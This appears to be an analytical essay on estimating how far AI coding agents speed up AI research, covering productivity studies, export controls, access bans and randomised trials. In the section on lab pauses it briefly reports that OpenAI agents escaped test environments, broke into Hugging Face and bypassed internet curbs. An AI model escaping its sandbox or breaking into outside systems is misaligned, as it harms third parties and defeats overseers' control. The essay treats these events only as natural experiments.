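A better-designed study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year, and the company put no limit on their use of AI tools. The main analysis covers 564 developers who were active for at least three months. Of these, 451 adopted Cursor or Claude Code and 113 had no recorded use of either.

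Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the starting level. This is a simple before-and-after figure like Anthropic's. The estimates shrink as the comparison gets stricter:

| Comparison | Rise in pull requests |
|---|---|
| Company average, early 2025 and April 2026 | 109% |
| Each developer before and after adoption, with one adjustment for the period after the target | 42% |
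| The same, with an adjustment for every calendar month | 22% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator | 18%, not statistically significant |
| A similar estimator by Borusyak and colleagues | 14%, weakly significant |

The last four rows average over developers who had just adopted AI and others who had used it for many months. He and colleagues prefer an estimate in which the effect can grow with the amount of AI-written code a developer has accumulated. At April 2026 usage levels, this estimate gives a gain of 46%. They concede that part of the gain is mechanical, since developers who ship more code also accumulate more AI-written lines.

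They also argue that the two strictest estimators understate the effect. Output rose steeply across the company in early 2026, even among developers who had not yet adopted, and these estimators treat that rise as a time trend rather than an effect of adoption. The argument is strongest if the supposed non-adopters were using AI without being recorded as adopters, and some were. Of the 113, 36 had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-authored. Counting them as adopters raises the 42% to 51%. But if something other than AI raised everyone's output, the stricter estimators are right to remove that rise.

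An estimate of 18% that isn't even weakly significant implies a 95% range at least as wide as −3% to +43%, so the data can't rule out either no effect or the 42% estimate from the simplest regression. Random assignment would help, although METR (2026) found that more developers now decline such trials because they don't want to work without AI.

Other checks make it more likely that at least some of the gain is real. Developers' output was flat before they adopted coding agents. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The effect was 44% in code projects created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it was indistinguishable from zero. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and has little old code, so the higher figure may better estimate the effect at Anthropic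 and similar laboratories.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. Reviewers were also overloaded, because the company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Anthropic reports the same bottleneck and also uses Claude to review code.

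### From lines of code to released software

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at six stages for more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using public activity and Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools.

Many developers who seem not to use AI may use it privately, which would make them a poor comparison group. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier. The comparison group is less likely to have used the tool, but the estimated effect also includes the effects of any other changes between the two years. Adopters may also start using a tool just as they get busy.

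To judge the size of these errors, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. They found that a paid GitHub plan had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%. Even if Docker's entire effect was spurious, it is only about a fifth of the 109% increase they found for agents that work alongside a developer.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer | All tools, including autonomous agents |
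|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

The figures are averages of individual percentage changes, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a gain of 100%. With agents that work alongside the developer, commits rose 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active quarter. Full-time engineers at a laboratory probably resemble the most active group. The average increase in releases also combines different results for different tools, with a rise of 29% for Claude Code users and close to zero for users of OpenAI's Codex.

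Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with the same constant-elasticity function that economists apply to researchers and compute. Here it combines the output of one stage with the human effort needed at the next. They fit it to the autocomplete results and get an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the earlier stage's output. If that output becomes A times as large and human effort stays fixed, the next stage's output is multiplied by:

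(0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplies lines of code by 3.28, and the formula predicts that this multiplies files by 1.55, close to the observed 1.51. Applied four more times, the formula predicts a 9% rise in releases, compared with an observed 10%. It predicts that even unlimited code would raise files by only 59% and releases by 9%, because people still have to check, combine and ship the code. The close fit is only modest support for the model, because the model has two adjustable numbers and only five stages to match. Agents do better than the model predicts at the middle stages, probably because they help directly with commits and pull requests.

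The benefit grows after adoption in both studies, but He and colleagues link the growth to accumulated use, while Demirer and colleagues credit better models. Among developers who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect fell and then stabilised while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were the best models behind it, then rose sharply with Opus 4.5. That pattern supports the explanation based on better models, but release timing is weak evidence. When He and colleagues added a fictitious model release in August 2025 to their regression, its estimated effect was as large as those of the real releases, because usage was climbing throughout.

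### From merged code to capability

Neither study measures AI research, where several more steps lie between merged code and a better model. An effect can shrink at each one:

1. **From merged code to experiments.** Much of a laboratory's code serves customers, and research code produces an experiment only when chips are free to run it. Anthropic says its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.
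2. **From experiments to algorithmic efficiency.** Most ideas don't become part of the final training run. When experiments become easier to set up, researchers will also try less promising ones, so twice as many experiments should bring less than twice as many discoveries.
3. **From algorithmic efficiency to capability.** At 6.5 ECI points per 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, a 10% gain is worth only 0.6.

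In the next table, each measured gain is treated as if it were a gain of the same size in research labour. The calculations use the earlier assumptions of a fixed stock of chips, an elasticity of 1 between labour and compute, a weight of 0.4 on labour and a return to research of 1.

| Measure of the gain | Research labour | Research effort | Eventual rise in the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lines of code | × 8 | × 2.30 | 5.4 points |
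| He and colleagues, raw pull requests | × 2.09 | × 1.34 | 1.9 points |
| He and colleagues, preferred estimate | × 1.46 | × 1.16 | 1.0 point |
| Demirer and colleagues, releases | × 1.30 | × 1.11 | 0.7 points |
| He and colleagues, Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator | × 1.18 | × 1.07 | 0.4 points |

The estimates range from less than a thirtieth to a third of the 16-point gain between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The choice of output measure and comparison group therefore matters more than most other uncertainties in the calculation. If the elasticity between labour and compute were 0.1, no estimate in the table could exceed about 0.4 points.

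None of the rows is a good estimate for a frontier laboratory. Software releases may not track research output, because a training script doesn't have to be ready for customers. Ordinary software development also needs few chips, so these studies leave out compute, which may be the tightest limit on AI research. The table's estimates would be too low if agents now choose better experiments or analyse results faster, since those gains may not appear as extra code. The developers in both studies also mostly used weaker models than Anthropic's staff had by the second half of 2026.

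### The same design at a laboratory

In an event study of a whole laboratory, a coding agent's effect would be hard to separate from other changes around its release date. Anthropic released Claude Code on the same day as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's compute spending rose 48% from that quarter to the next, and hiring continued throughout. A jump in research output that spring could reflect the agent, the better model behind it, the extra compute or the new staff.

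A laboratory may also start using an agent before its public launch. Anthropic's chart of code per person marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release. An analyst who used the release date would count months of agent use in the "before" period and probably underestimate the effect.

When adoption is fast, there are soon no teams without agents left to compare against. If every team at a laboratory took up agents within six weeks, Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator could measure only the first six weeks of the benefit. Those weeks are a poor guide to later effects. In the simplest event study by He and colleagues, developers' output took about nine months to double. Demirer and colleagues saw a large initial burst of activity, apparently from people trying out the tool, and relied on weeks 21 to 30 instead.

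Capability gains appear even later. A training method that an agent helps to find in March may not reach the public until a model is released in autumn, together with the work of many other teams. Suppose a laboratory's teams adopted agents steadily over a year, and this eventually raised capability by 1 ECI point. On the earlier assumption about how quickly extra effort speeds up discovery, only about a quarter of a point would have appeared by the end of that year. That is too small to detect in a handful of model releases whose scores vary by several points for other reasons.

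Teams at a laboratory also compete for the same chips. For example, two teams might each run 50 experiments a month on a full cluster. If one adopts agents, prepares experiments faster and takes a larger share of the machines, it might then run 70 while the other runs 30. By comparing the two teams, the event study would show a gain of 40 experiments, although the laboratory still runs 100 in total. In ordinary software, adopters' extra pull requests could have a similar effect if they lengthen the review queue and delay their colleagues' work.

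### What records by team would permit

A laboratory's internal records could solve some of these problems. The most useful would be, for each team and week:

- the amount of agent use, starting with the first internal trials
- the number of researchers and the chips available to them
- the experiments that the team planned, started and finished
- the findings that went into a final training run

An analyst could use these records to estimate the effect of agents at each step separately and see where it shrinks. If agents doubled the number of planned experiments but finished experiments rose only 10%, chips would be the likely bottleneck. If finished experiments doubled but few more findings reached the final run, the extra experiments were probably less promising. The time records that Chan and colleagues recommend would also show whether people use the hours they save on coding to choose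 better experiments or to review what agents wrote.

The records would also let the laboratory use a better outcome measure than the next model's score. Each month, it could train a small model with its latest methods and measure how much compute the model needs to reach a fixed score. The laboratory could then track algorithmic efficiency without waiting for a release. This test would miss methods that help only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that such methods account for a large part of past progress, so the laboratory would occasionally need to repeat the test at a larger scale.

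Even after every team had adopted agents, some would use them more than others, but teams choose how much to use them. In the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters were already far more productive than their coworkers before they had the tools. A laboratory's heaviest users might likewise be its best researchers, or the teams whose projects suit agents. Restrictions that teams don't choose, such as an unexpected loss of access, would be more informative.

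## Natural experiments and instruments

An unexpected loss of access to chips or AI assistance is informative because nobody at the laboratory timed it to suit the research. Economists call such an event a natural experiment. It can serve as an instrument if it shifts one input and affects the outcome only through that input. A flood, an export rule or a legal order might change access to chips or AI assistance alone while everything else stays on trend. That would provide the separate variation in inputs that the time series lacks.

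### Relevance and exclusion

Take two similar laboratories, one of which loses a shipment of chips in a flood. Over the next half year it has 10% less experimental compute than its rival, and its algorithmic efficiency ends up 4% lower. The estimated elasticity is the ratio of the two changes:

elasticity = change in outcome ÷ change in input = 4% ÷ 10% = 0.4

This works if the flood changed the amount of compute (relevance) and affected efficiency only through compute (exclusion). If the laboratory rented replacements within a week, relevance is weak, and the analyst is dividing by a change in compute close to zero. Exclusion fails if engineers spent weeks repairing the building. It also fails if the cause of the event affects research directly, as when a laboratory cancels a shipment because its experiments are going badly.

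An analyst can check relevance against records of the input but usually has to argue for exclusion. Small violations of exclusion bias the estimate more when relevance is weak. If the repairs alone lowered efficiency by 1%, the estimate above would rise from 0.4 to 0.5. If the laboratory had also replaced most of the chips, so that compute fell by only 2%, the same repairs would raise the estimate to 0.9.

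### Chip controls on China

US export controls were the largest outside shock to compute. The government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with the rules.

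Sources disagree about how much compute the controls removed. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) points out that DeepSeek used Nvidia's chips for V3 instead of Huawei's because Chinese chips were scarcer and weaker and had poorer software, which suggests that Chinese developers had no easy replacement. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), however, calls the controls permeable and describes how Tencent powered its Hunyuan-Large model with H20 chips, which the rules then still allowed. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* judges that China has enough chips to match the scale of leading American training runs, which it puts at about 100,000 chips. But the elasticity's denominator requires the compute of individual developers, which a national total doesn't show.

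The comparison group is also a problem. In written testimony to a US House committee, the analyst Kyle Chan said that Chinese developers lack compute because of the controls, weaker domestic chips, and far less capital than American companies can raise. A simple comparison between the two countries would attribute the effect of all three to the controls. Comparing Chinese models before and after the controls is hardly possible, because the first controls came less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so there is almost no earlier record of comparable Chinese models.

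The controls may also have changed what researchers work on. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that scarce compute pushed Chinese engineers to innovate, and Chan describes them turning to algorithmic fixes. RAND disagrees, because American companies also constantly try to get more from a fixed compute budget. An efficient Chinese model therefore isn't evidence that the controls produced it.

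If Brookings is right, the controls measure the effect of losing chips after a developer has adapted, whereas growth accounting needs the effect of compute with all else fixed. At the usual 6.5 ECI points per log unit, halving training compute should lower ECI by 4.5 points. If researchers who switched to efficiency work recovered 2 of those points, the estimate would be only 3.6 points per log unit. That would be a reasonable estimate of the effect after adaptation, but much too low as the weight on compute in growth accounting.

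The controls also affect the American comparison group, whatever their net effect on AI progress, because American laboratories can adopt the efficiency methods that Chinese ones publish. For this reason, *Archimedes's Shortform* suggests that the controls might speed up AI progress worldwide. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that compute for experiments is one of the main drivers of algorithmic progress, so those methods were unlikely to make up for the lost pace.

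AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that the chip restrictions did not stop Chinese laboratories from building highly competitive models. This does not show that compute has little effect on capability, because the controls may have removed little compute, or borrowed methods may have made up for the loss.

A sudden loosening of export controls would make a better test than the slow tightening, because there is now a record of Chinese models to compare with. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would supply more computing power than the country could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. If some Chinese developers received their chips months before others for bureaucratic reasons, the analyst could compare them with one another instead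 of with American developers.

### Old contracts and late buildings

Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months before delivery. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to the company's prospectus, this compute base "did not fluctuate with in-period demand". Capacity that arrives this quarter under an old contract can't be a response to a discovery made last month, so an analyst could use contracted capacity as an instrument for actual compute. This would reduce the bias that arises when a lucky discovery raises both the index and the budget.

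The contracts also stay in force when research disappoints. About 80% of the commitments in Anthropic's draft prospectus are non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. But Anthropic can leave the SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in early 2027.

Even so, old contracts have been losing relevance as an instrument for research compute. Short-term capacity made up about half of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026, and the company can buy more of it whenever a project looks promising. Anthropic also decides how to divide its chips between research and customers after they arrive, so an old contract fixes the total but not the share used for research.

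Exclusion is the harder condition to meet here because the contracts, like past spending in a time series, reflect what managers expected. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging growth by a year could bankrupt the company, Hindustan Times reports. That gives him a strong reason to forecast well. If his managers foresaw in early 2025 that coding agents would speed up research, they would have ordered more chips for 2026, and the instrumental-variable estimate would count part of the agents' contribution as an effect of those chips.

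Late delivery is more promising because it is unexpected. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* lists risks from the prospectus, including permit problems, lawsuits and supply-chain disruptions holding up power connections. A court case about a power line has little to do with how good a laboratory's ideas are. A worldwide chip shortage is less useful because it affects every laboratory at once, leaving no unaffected laboratory for comparison.

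A laboratory can choose how to split a compute shortage between customers and research, though. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) notes that if data centres arrive late, Anthropic can't serve its customers and revenue falls short. If the company turns customers away to protect research, the delay barely changes research compute and so fails the relevance condition for an instrument. If the lost revenue slows hiring, the delay affects AI progress through staff as well as compute.

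The company's records could show which of these happened. Nscale, one of Anthropic's suppliers, bills only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, so comparing invoices with the agreed schedule would give the length of each delay. Comparing research compute before and after a delay would show whether the delay affected research. This would give an estimate of compute's contribution, but would narrow the estimate of AI's share only indirectly, because the remainder would still combine AI assistance with staff, data and other factors.

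### Hiring raids and mergers

In 2025 leading laboratories hired researchers away from one another, sometimes in groups. For the laboratory that loses them, this is a sudden but small fall in staff. If a laboratory with 1,000 researchers loses ten, each as productive as ten ordinary colleagues, it loses about 9% of its research labour. With a weight of 0.4 on labour and a return to research of 1, that loss eventually lowers capability by about a quarter of an ECI point, which is too little to detect in a few model releases.

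Raids also fail on exclusion. Recruiters target people whose work is succeeding, so a raid tends to follow a good period and may come just before an ordinary one. The researchers also take their knowledge of methods with them, so the hiring laboratory gains ideas as well as labour, though the laboratory they left may still have those ideas.

Mergers are worse natural experiments because they change several inputs at once. SpaceX bought xAI earlier in 2026 and completed its $60 billion purchase of the company behind Cursor, a coding tool, on 14 August, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. The second deal gave xAI's owner more engineers and a coding agent at the same time. If xAI's next model is unusually good, researchers won't be able to tell from the merger whether the engineers or the agent were responsible.

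### Italy without ChatGPT

Italy's ban on ChatGPT is the only event in this group with a proper published estimate of the effect of AI assistance. The country's data protection authority blocked the chatbot on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban late that month. The order was unrelated to how Italian programmers were performing, which is an advantage over studying voluntary adoption.

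Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. For four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and four after it, stopping before Good Friday, they recorded whether each user did any productive work on a public project that day. Users did so on about 23% of days.

| Group | Change in days with output | Standard error | Change relative to the average |
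|---|---|---|---|
| All users | +0.6 points | 0.8 | +3% |
| Accounts created since 2017 | +1.9 points | 1.1 | +8% |
| Older accounts | −0.8 points | 1.1 | −3% |

Only the middle row is even weakly significant, and its sign is the opposite of what most people would expect. Without ChatGPT, users with newer accounts worked on more days, and the measure of how often project owners accepted their changes rose by almost half. Across all users, closing issues (marking reported problems as solved) became about a third less common. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT misled less experienced programmers and helped others with routine work. They cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. Account age is only a rough measure of experience, though.

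Their checks support the design. A pretend ban a week earlier produced nothing similar, nor did one in the week before Easter 2022.

The result is still fragile. A year earlier, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that the same ban cut output by around 50% for two business days among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation. The 95% range for that estimate runs from roughly 10% to 90%. That version covered just over 8,000 users and measured output by releases, the finished versions of a program, which users publish on only about 2% of days. Broader measures of output showed no significant change. The later version, with a larger sample and a different measure, found no clear overall effect.

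Relevance is the main weakness. Italian programmers could still use Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub Copilot, which completes code as they type. Searches for virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, jumped after the ban. Nobody knows how many of the programmers in the study used ChatGPT before the ban or how many stopped.

Without that number, the null result is almost uninformative. The 95% range for all users runs from a 4% fall in active days to a 9% rise. If the ban stopped one programmer in ten from using ChatGPT, the effect on those who stopped could be ten times as large, from a fall of nearly 40% to a rise of about 90%.

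The exclusion restriction is doubtful too. In the 2023 version, Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the drop in releases probably came from the time people spent getting around the ban. If so, treating the drop as a measure of ChatGPT's value would exaggerate what AI contributed.

I would give this study almost no weight as evidence about AI research, because it covers a 2023 chatbot, four days of mostly public code, and programmers who, with few exceptions, did not work on frontier models. Its design is still worth copying at an AI laboratory.

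### Outages and access cut-offs

Service outages are shorter than the Italian ban but far more frequent, so an analyst can average over many of them. Each outage also happens at a specific time, which makes it easy to compare output just before and during it. The timing isn't perfectly random, since a service is more likely to fail when a new model attracts many users.

AI outages are too short to be used to estimate how much AI assistance contributes to the next model. A four-hour outage takes up 2.5% of a working month. Even if engineers got only half as much done without their agents, monthly output would fall by 1.25%, and they could make up some of that in the evening. An outage also interrupts work that people had planned around an agent, so the loss per hour may be larger than it would be at a laboratory organised to manage without agents. Outages could still give a good estimate of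 how much code engineers write per hour with and without AI.

Cut-offs by governments and suppliers last longer. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). Anthropic couldn't quickly sort users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July. If that was Fable, which came out in June, the interruption lasted less than a month.

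The order is a better instrument than the Italian ban because it removed much stronger models and users couldn't evade it by disguising their location. Other developers that relied on Claude lost an assistant without losing any chips or staff, though they could switch to OpenAI's models or older versions of Claude. The most informative case would be inside Anthropic, if foreign employees lost a model for a few weeks while American colleagues on the same team kept it, because citizenship has little to do with how a person's experiments are going that month.

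A permanent lack of access is much less useful than a sudden loss of it. Kreitmeir and Raschky list China among the countries where ChatGPT is unavailable, but there is no date on which Chinese laboratories lost access. Many have also had domestic models to use. The difference in access is another reason Chinese and American developers are not comparable, which further weakens the export controls as an instrument for compute.

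On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced its own cut-off in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. The company proposed to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November because it did not trust SpaceX to respect its terms.

This is close to useless as an instrument. Cursor's chief executive says OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its traffic. International Business Times Australia notes that users could keep using the models through their own OpenAI account or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. If half of that 5% switched without trouble and the other half lost a fifth of their output, total output would fall by 0.5%. Eleven weeks' notice also gave everyone time to prepare.

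Other changes also overlap with the shut-off date. OpenAI decided not to supply future models to Cursor in the meantime, so Cursor users' disadvantage could begin before November. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Anthropic promised more compute for Claude within Cursor, so these users might end up with more AI assistance than before.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

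The events closest to AI research happened inside the laboratories. OpenAI slowed development of Astra, its next model, after its agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, according to Engadget. In August the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until the 28th, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). It had also stopped internal work with Astra that didn't meet tighter controls, Reuters reported.

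After another incident in September, OpenAI went further and paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of those models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Coding agents need tools to edit files and run programs, so the pause stopped OpenAI's best agents at the same time as its training.

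A pause that stops both training and agents for a few weeks can't separate their effects, because the two inputs are still collinear. If progress slows by 10% during the pause, the slowdown could come entirely from the loss of training, entirely from the loss of agents, or from any mixture of the two.

A second event that changed only AI assistance or only training would help separate their effects. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had temporarily halted internal use of a long-horizon model, which can work on a task for a long time without help. If training and experiments continued, the halt removed one kind of AI assistance and left the laboratory's chips and staff in place. If progress fell by 4% during that halt and by 10% during a comparable full pause, training would account for the remaining 6 percentage points when staff lack the model. Training might contribute more when staff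 have the model, because some of the gain requires both, which is also why their shares can add up to more than 100%.

Anthropic's pause is the closest example of the opposite case. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped training in some higher-risk practice environments for several weeks in August. If staff still had access to their agents throughout, the pause affected only training, and only part of it. Anthropic and OpenAI differ in so many ways that subtracting one company's loss from the other's would be unreliable.

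Unlike the Italian ban, all of these events began when a model did something alarming and the laboratory stopped using it. Highly capable models are more likely to do such things, so the next release may look impressive for reasons unrelated to the pause. Investigating an incident also takes up researchers' time, so output falls even if losing the model made no difference.

Comparing teams within the company partly addresses this problem. Suppose one team had used the halted model to prepare half of its experiments and another team only a tenth. During the halt, the number of finished experiments falls by 22% on the first team and 6% on the second. The first team's reliance on the model was 40 percentage points higher and its output fell by 16 points more, which is 0.4 points of output per point of reliance. By this estimate, losing the model reduced the first team's output by 20%. The other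 2 points of the drop were common to both teams and probably reflect the disruption.

This estimate still depends on what staff could use instead. If they used last month's model, the estimate measures the new model's advantage over the old one. The total contribution of AI assistance could be many times larger.

It is also an estimate of finished experiments, and the event is too short to estimate the effect on capability. A laboratory that gains 15 index points a year, 41% of them from better methods, gains about half a point from better methods in four weeks. If a halt cut research effort by 20% and discovery fell by half that percentage, the loss would be around 0.05 points, far too small to detect in a model's score.

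### Ranking the candidates

The events below are ranked by how well each could isolate one input if the right records existed, with the most weight on events that change AI assistance at a laboratory.

| Rank | Event | Input that moves | Duration | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI's halt to internal use of one model | AI assistance | Temporary | Staff can use other models |
| 2 | US order on Mythos and Fable | AI assistance | Probably under a month for one model | Rival assistants remain |
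| 3 | Late data centres | Compute | Months | Customers may bear the shortage |
| 4 | Service outages | AI assistance | Hours | Too short to affect research |
| 5 | Capacity under old contracts | Compute | Years | Reflects expected progress |
| 6 | Export controls | Compute in China | Years | Lost compute unknown, methods spread |
| 7 | Italy's ban | AI assistance | Four weeks | Old chatbot, few AI researchers |
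| 8 | Cursor's loss of OpenAI models | AI assistance | Permanent, if carried out | Easy to replace |
| 9 | OpenAI's August and September pauses | Training and AI assistance | Weeks | Both move together |
| 10 | Hiring raids and mergers | Staff and much else | Lasting | Ideas and tools move too |

The top two natural experiments rank close together. A government order is less tied to the laboratory's own research than an internal safety decision, but the internal halt happened at a company that makes frontier models, and the company can see exactly who used the halted model. Data centre delays would rank first if the aim were to measure the effect of compute.

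OpenAI could make its halt usable as a natural experiment with the weekly team records that an event study needs, covering several months before and after the halt. It would also need the dates the halt began and ended for each team, when staff first heard about it, and the hours each team spent on the incident. The records must show which models each team used, because otherwise nobody can tell how much assistance the halt removed.

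To estimate how the experiments affected capability, OpenAI could check a year later how many of those finished before, during and after the halt had contributed a method to a final training run. It could also measure how much compute each method saved.

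## Randomised experiments on AI access, compute and staff

A laboratory can choose at random which of its researchers lose access to AI, rather than waiting for an incident or a government order to remove it. Suppose a coin flip decides which teams may use AI agents for the next two months. The coin flip doesn't depend on how promising a team's project is, how many chips it has or how good its people are, so on average the two groups are alike in all of these. If the teams with agents produce 30% more, and the gap is too large to be luck, the agents caused it. AI use and compute can have a correlation of 0.99 in a time series, but random assignment brings it to zero, apart from chance.

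Comparing groups with and without agents measures what agents add at the laboratory's current level of chips and staff, with all else held fixed. It misses any benefit that reaches both groups, such as a better training library that agents wrote last year, and the effect of chips bought with AI revenue. A trial in late 2026 would also measure only the agents in use then, so it couldn't establish how much of the progress since early 2025 was due to AI. Nobody is going to randomise access to agents between whole companies such as OpenAI and Google.

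### The slowdown of early 2025

The best-known trial of AI coding tools found that they slowed developers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour.

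Each developer listed real tasks from their own project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and developers could use AI on 136 of them but not on the other 110. When AI was allowed, they mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they did not have to use AI.

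Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts a cut of 38%.

Fixing the tasks before randomisation made a large difference to the measured effect. On tasks that allowed AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work. Counting lines per actual hour would have shown a gain of roughly a quarter from the same work. Earlier field experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and elsewhere found 26% more completed tasks, with wide variation between experiments, according to *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026). Becker and colleagues object that trials in working companies have used outcomes such as the number of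 pull requests, which developers can raise by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

The participants also differed in experience. The gains in the largest field experiment were greatest among less experienced developers, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), whereas METR's participants knew their projects very well. Those projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising the slowdown to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models. The result is now mainly useful as a starting point, and Cunningham and colleagues cite it as a reason to estimate that AI had about zero effect on engineering when Claude Code came out.

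### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. AI now seemed to save time, with returning developers taking 18% less (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). But METR called these figures an unreliable signal in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) and said it would redesign the study.

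The main problem arose before randomisation. More developers declined to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

Suppose all of a developer's tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 10% on half of them and by 60% on the other half. The true saving is 35%, but if the developer withholds half of the second group from the trial, the trial finds a saving of about 27%. Random assignment still gives an unbiased estimate for the submitted tasks, but those are increasingly the tasks on which AI helps least. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. This selection occurred even in the first trial. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some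 thoughts* that they had withheld tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

Problems that arise after random assignment are worse in principle, because they undo the randomisation. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the longest tasks in that condition, the average time for the remaining ones falls, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

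Agents also make recorded task times unreliable. A developer who runs an agent on one task while working on another may record two hours for each, although both were finished in the same two hours. If each task would have taken two hours without AI, the trial finds no gain even though output has doubled.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, fixed tasks that everyone attempts, and random assignment of developers instead of tasks. Assigning developers stops them from choosing tasks to suit the random assignment. But it deters AI enthusiasts even more, because they might have to give up AI altogether, and it needs more participants for the same precision. METR's research list shows no newer randomised trial of developers up to 20 November 2026.

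People designing a trial must also choose whether to test the tasks people did before AI or the tasks they do now. With an agent, a researcher might draw fifty charts in the time that two used to take. That is a 25-fold gain in charts, but most of the extra ones are worth little. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives reasons to expect the gain in value to lie between the gain on old tasks and the gain on new ones. The gain measured on tasks from an old to-do list should therefore be a lower limit on the gain in value, and the gain measured on today's tasks should be an upper limit.

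### Better AI instead of none

Staff at an AI laboratory would probably resist losing their AI agents at least as much as METR's developers did, but they might accept being randomly assigned either this month's model or last year's. As *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out, randomised field experiments have compared access to AI with no access. Cunningham and colleagues instead want a trial that measures the effect of extra capability, because their test for self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much research effort rises with each additional ECI point.

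*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* reports an experiment close to this design, though not on research. According to *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, a post about the study, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers were each randomly assigned one of 13 models, which differed in training compute. Each year of model progress cut task time by 8%, so people did about 8.7% more per hour. If the index rose by 8 to 15 points a year over that period, each point raised output per hour by about 0.6 to 1.1%, compared with a threshold of 15% for self-sustaining acceleration. Consulting tasks are a poor stand-in for AI research, where coding agents do much more of the work, but a similar trial with research engineers would directly measure the equivalent figure for AI research.

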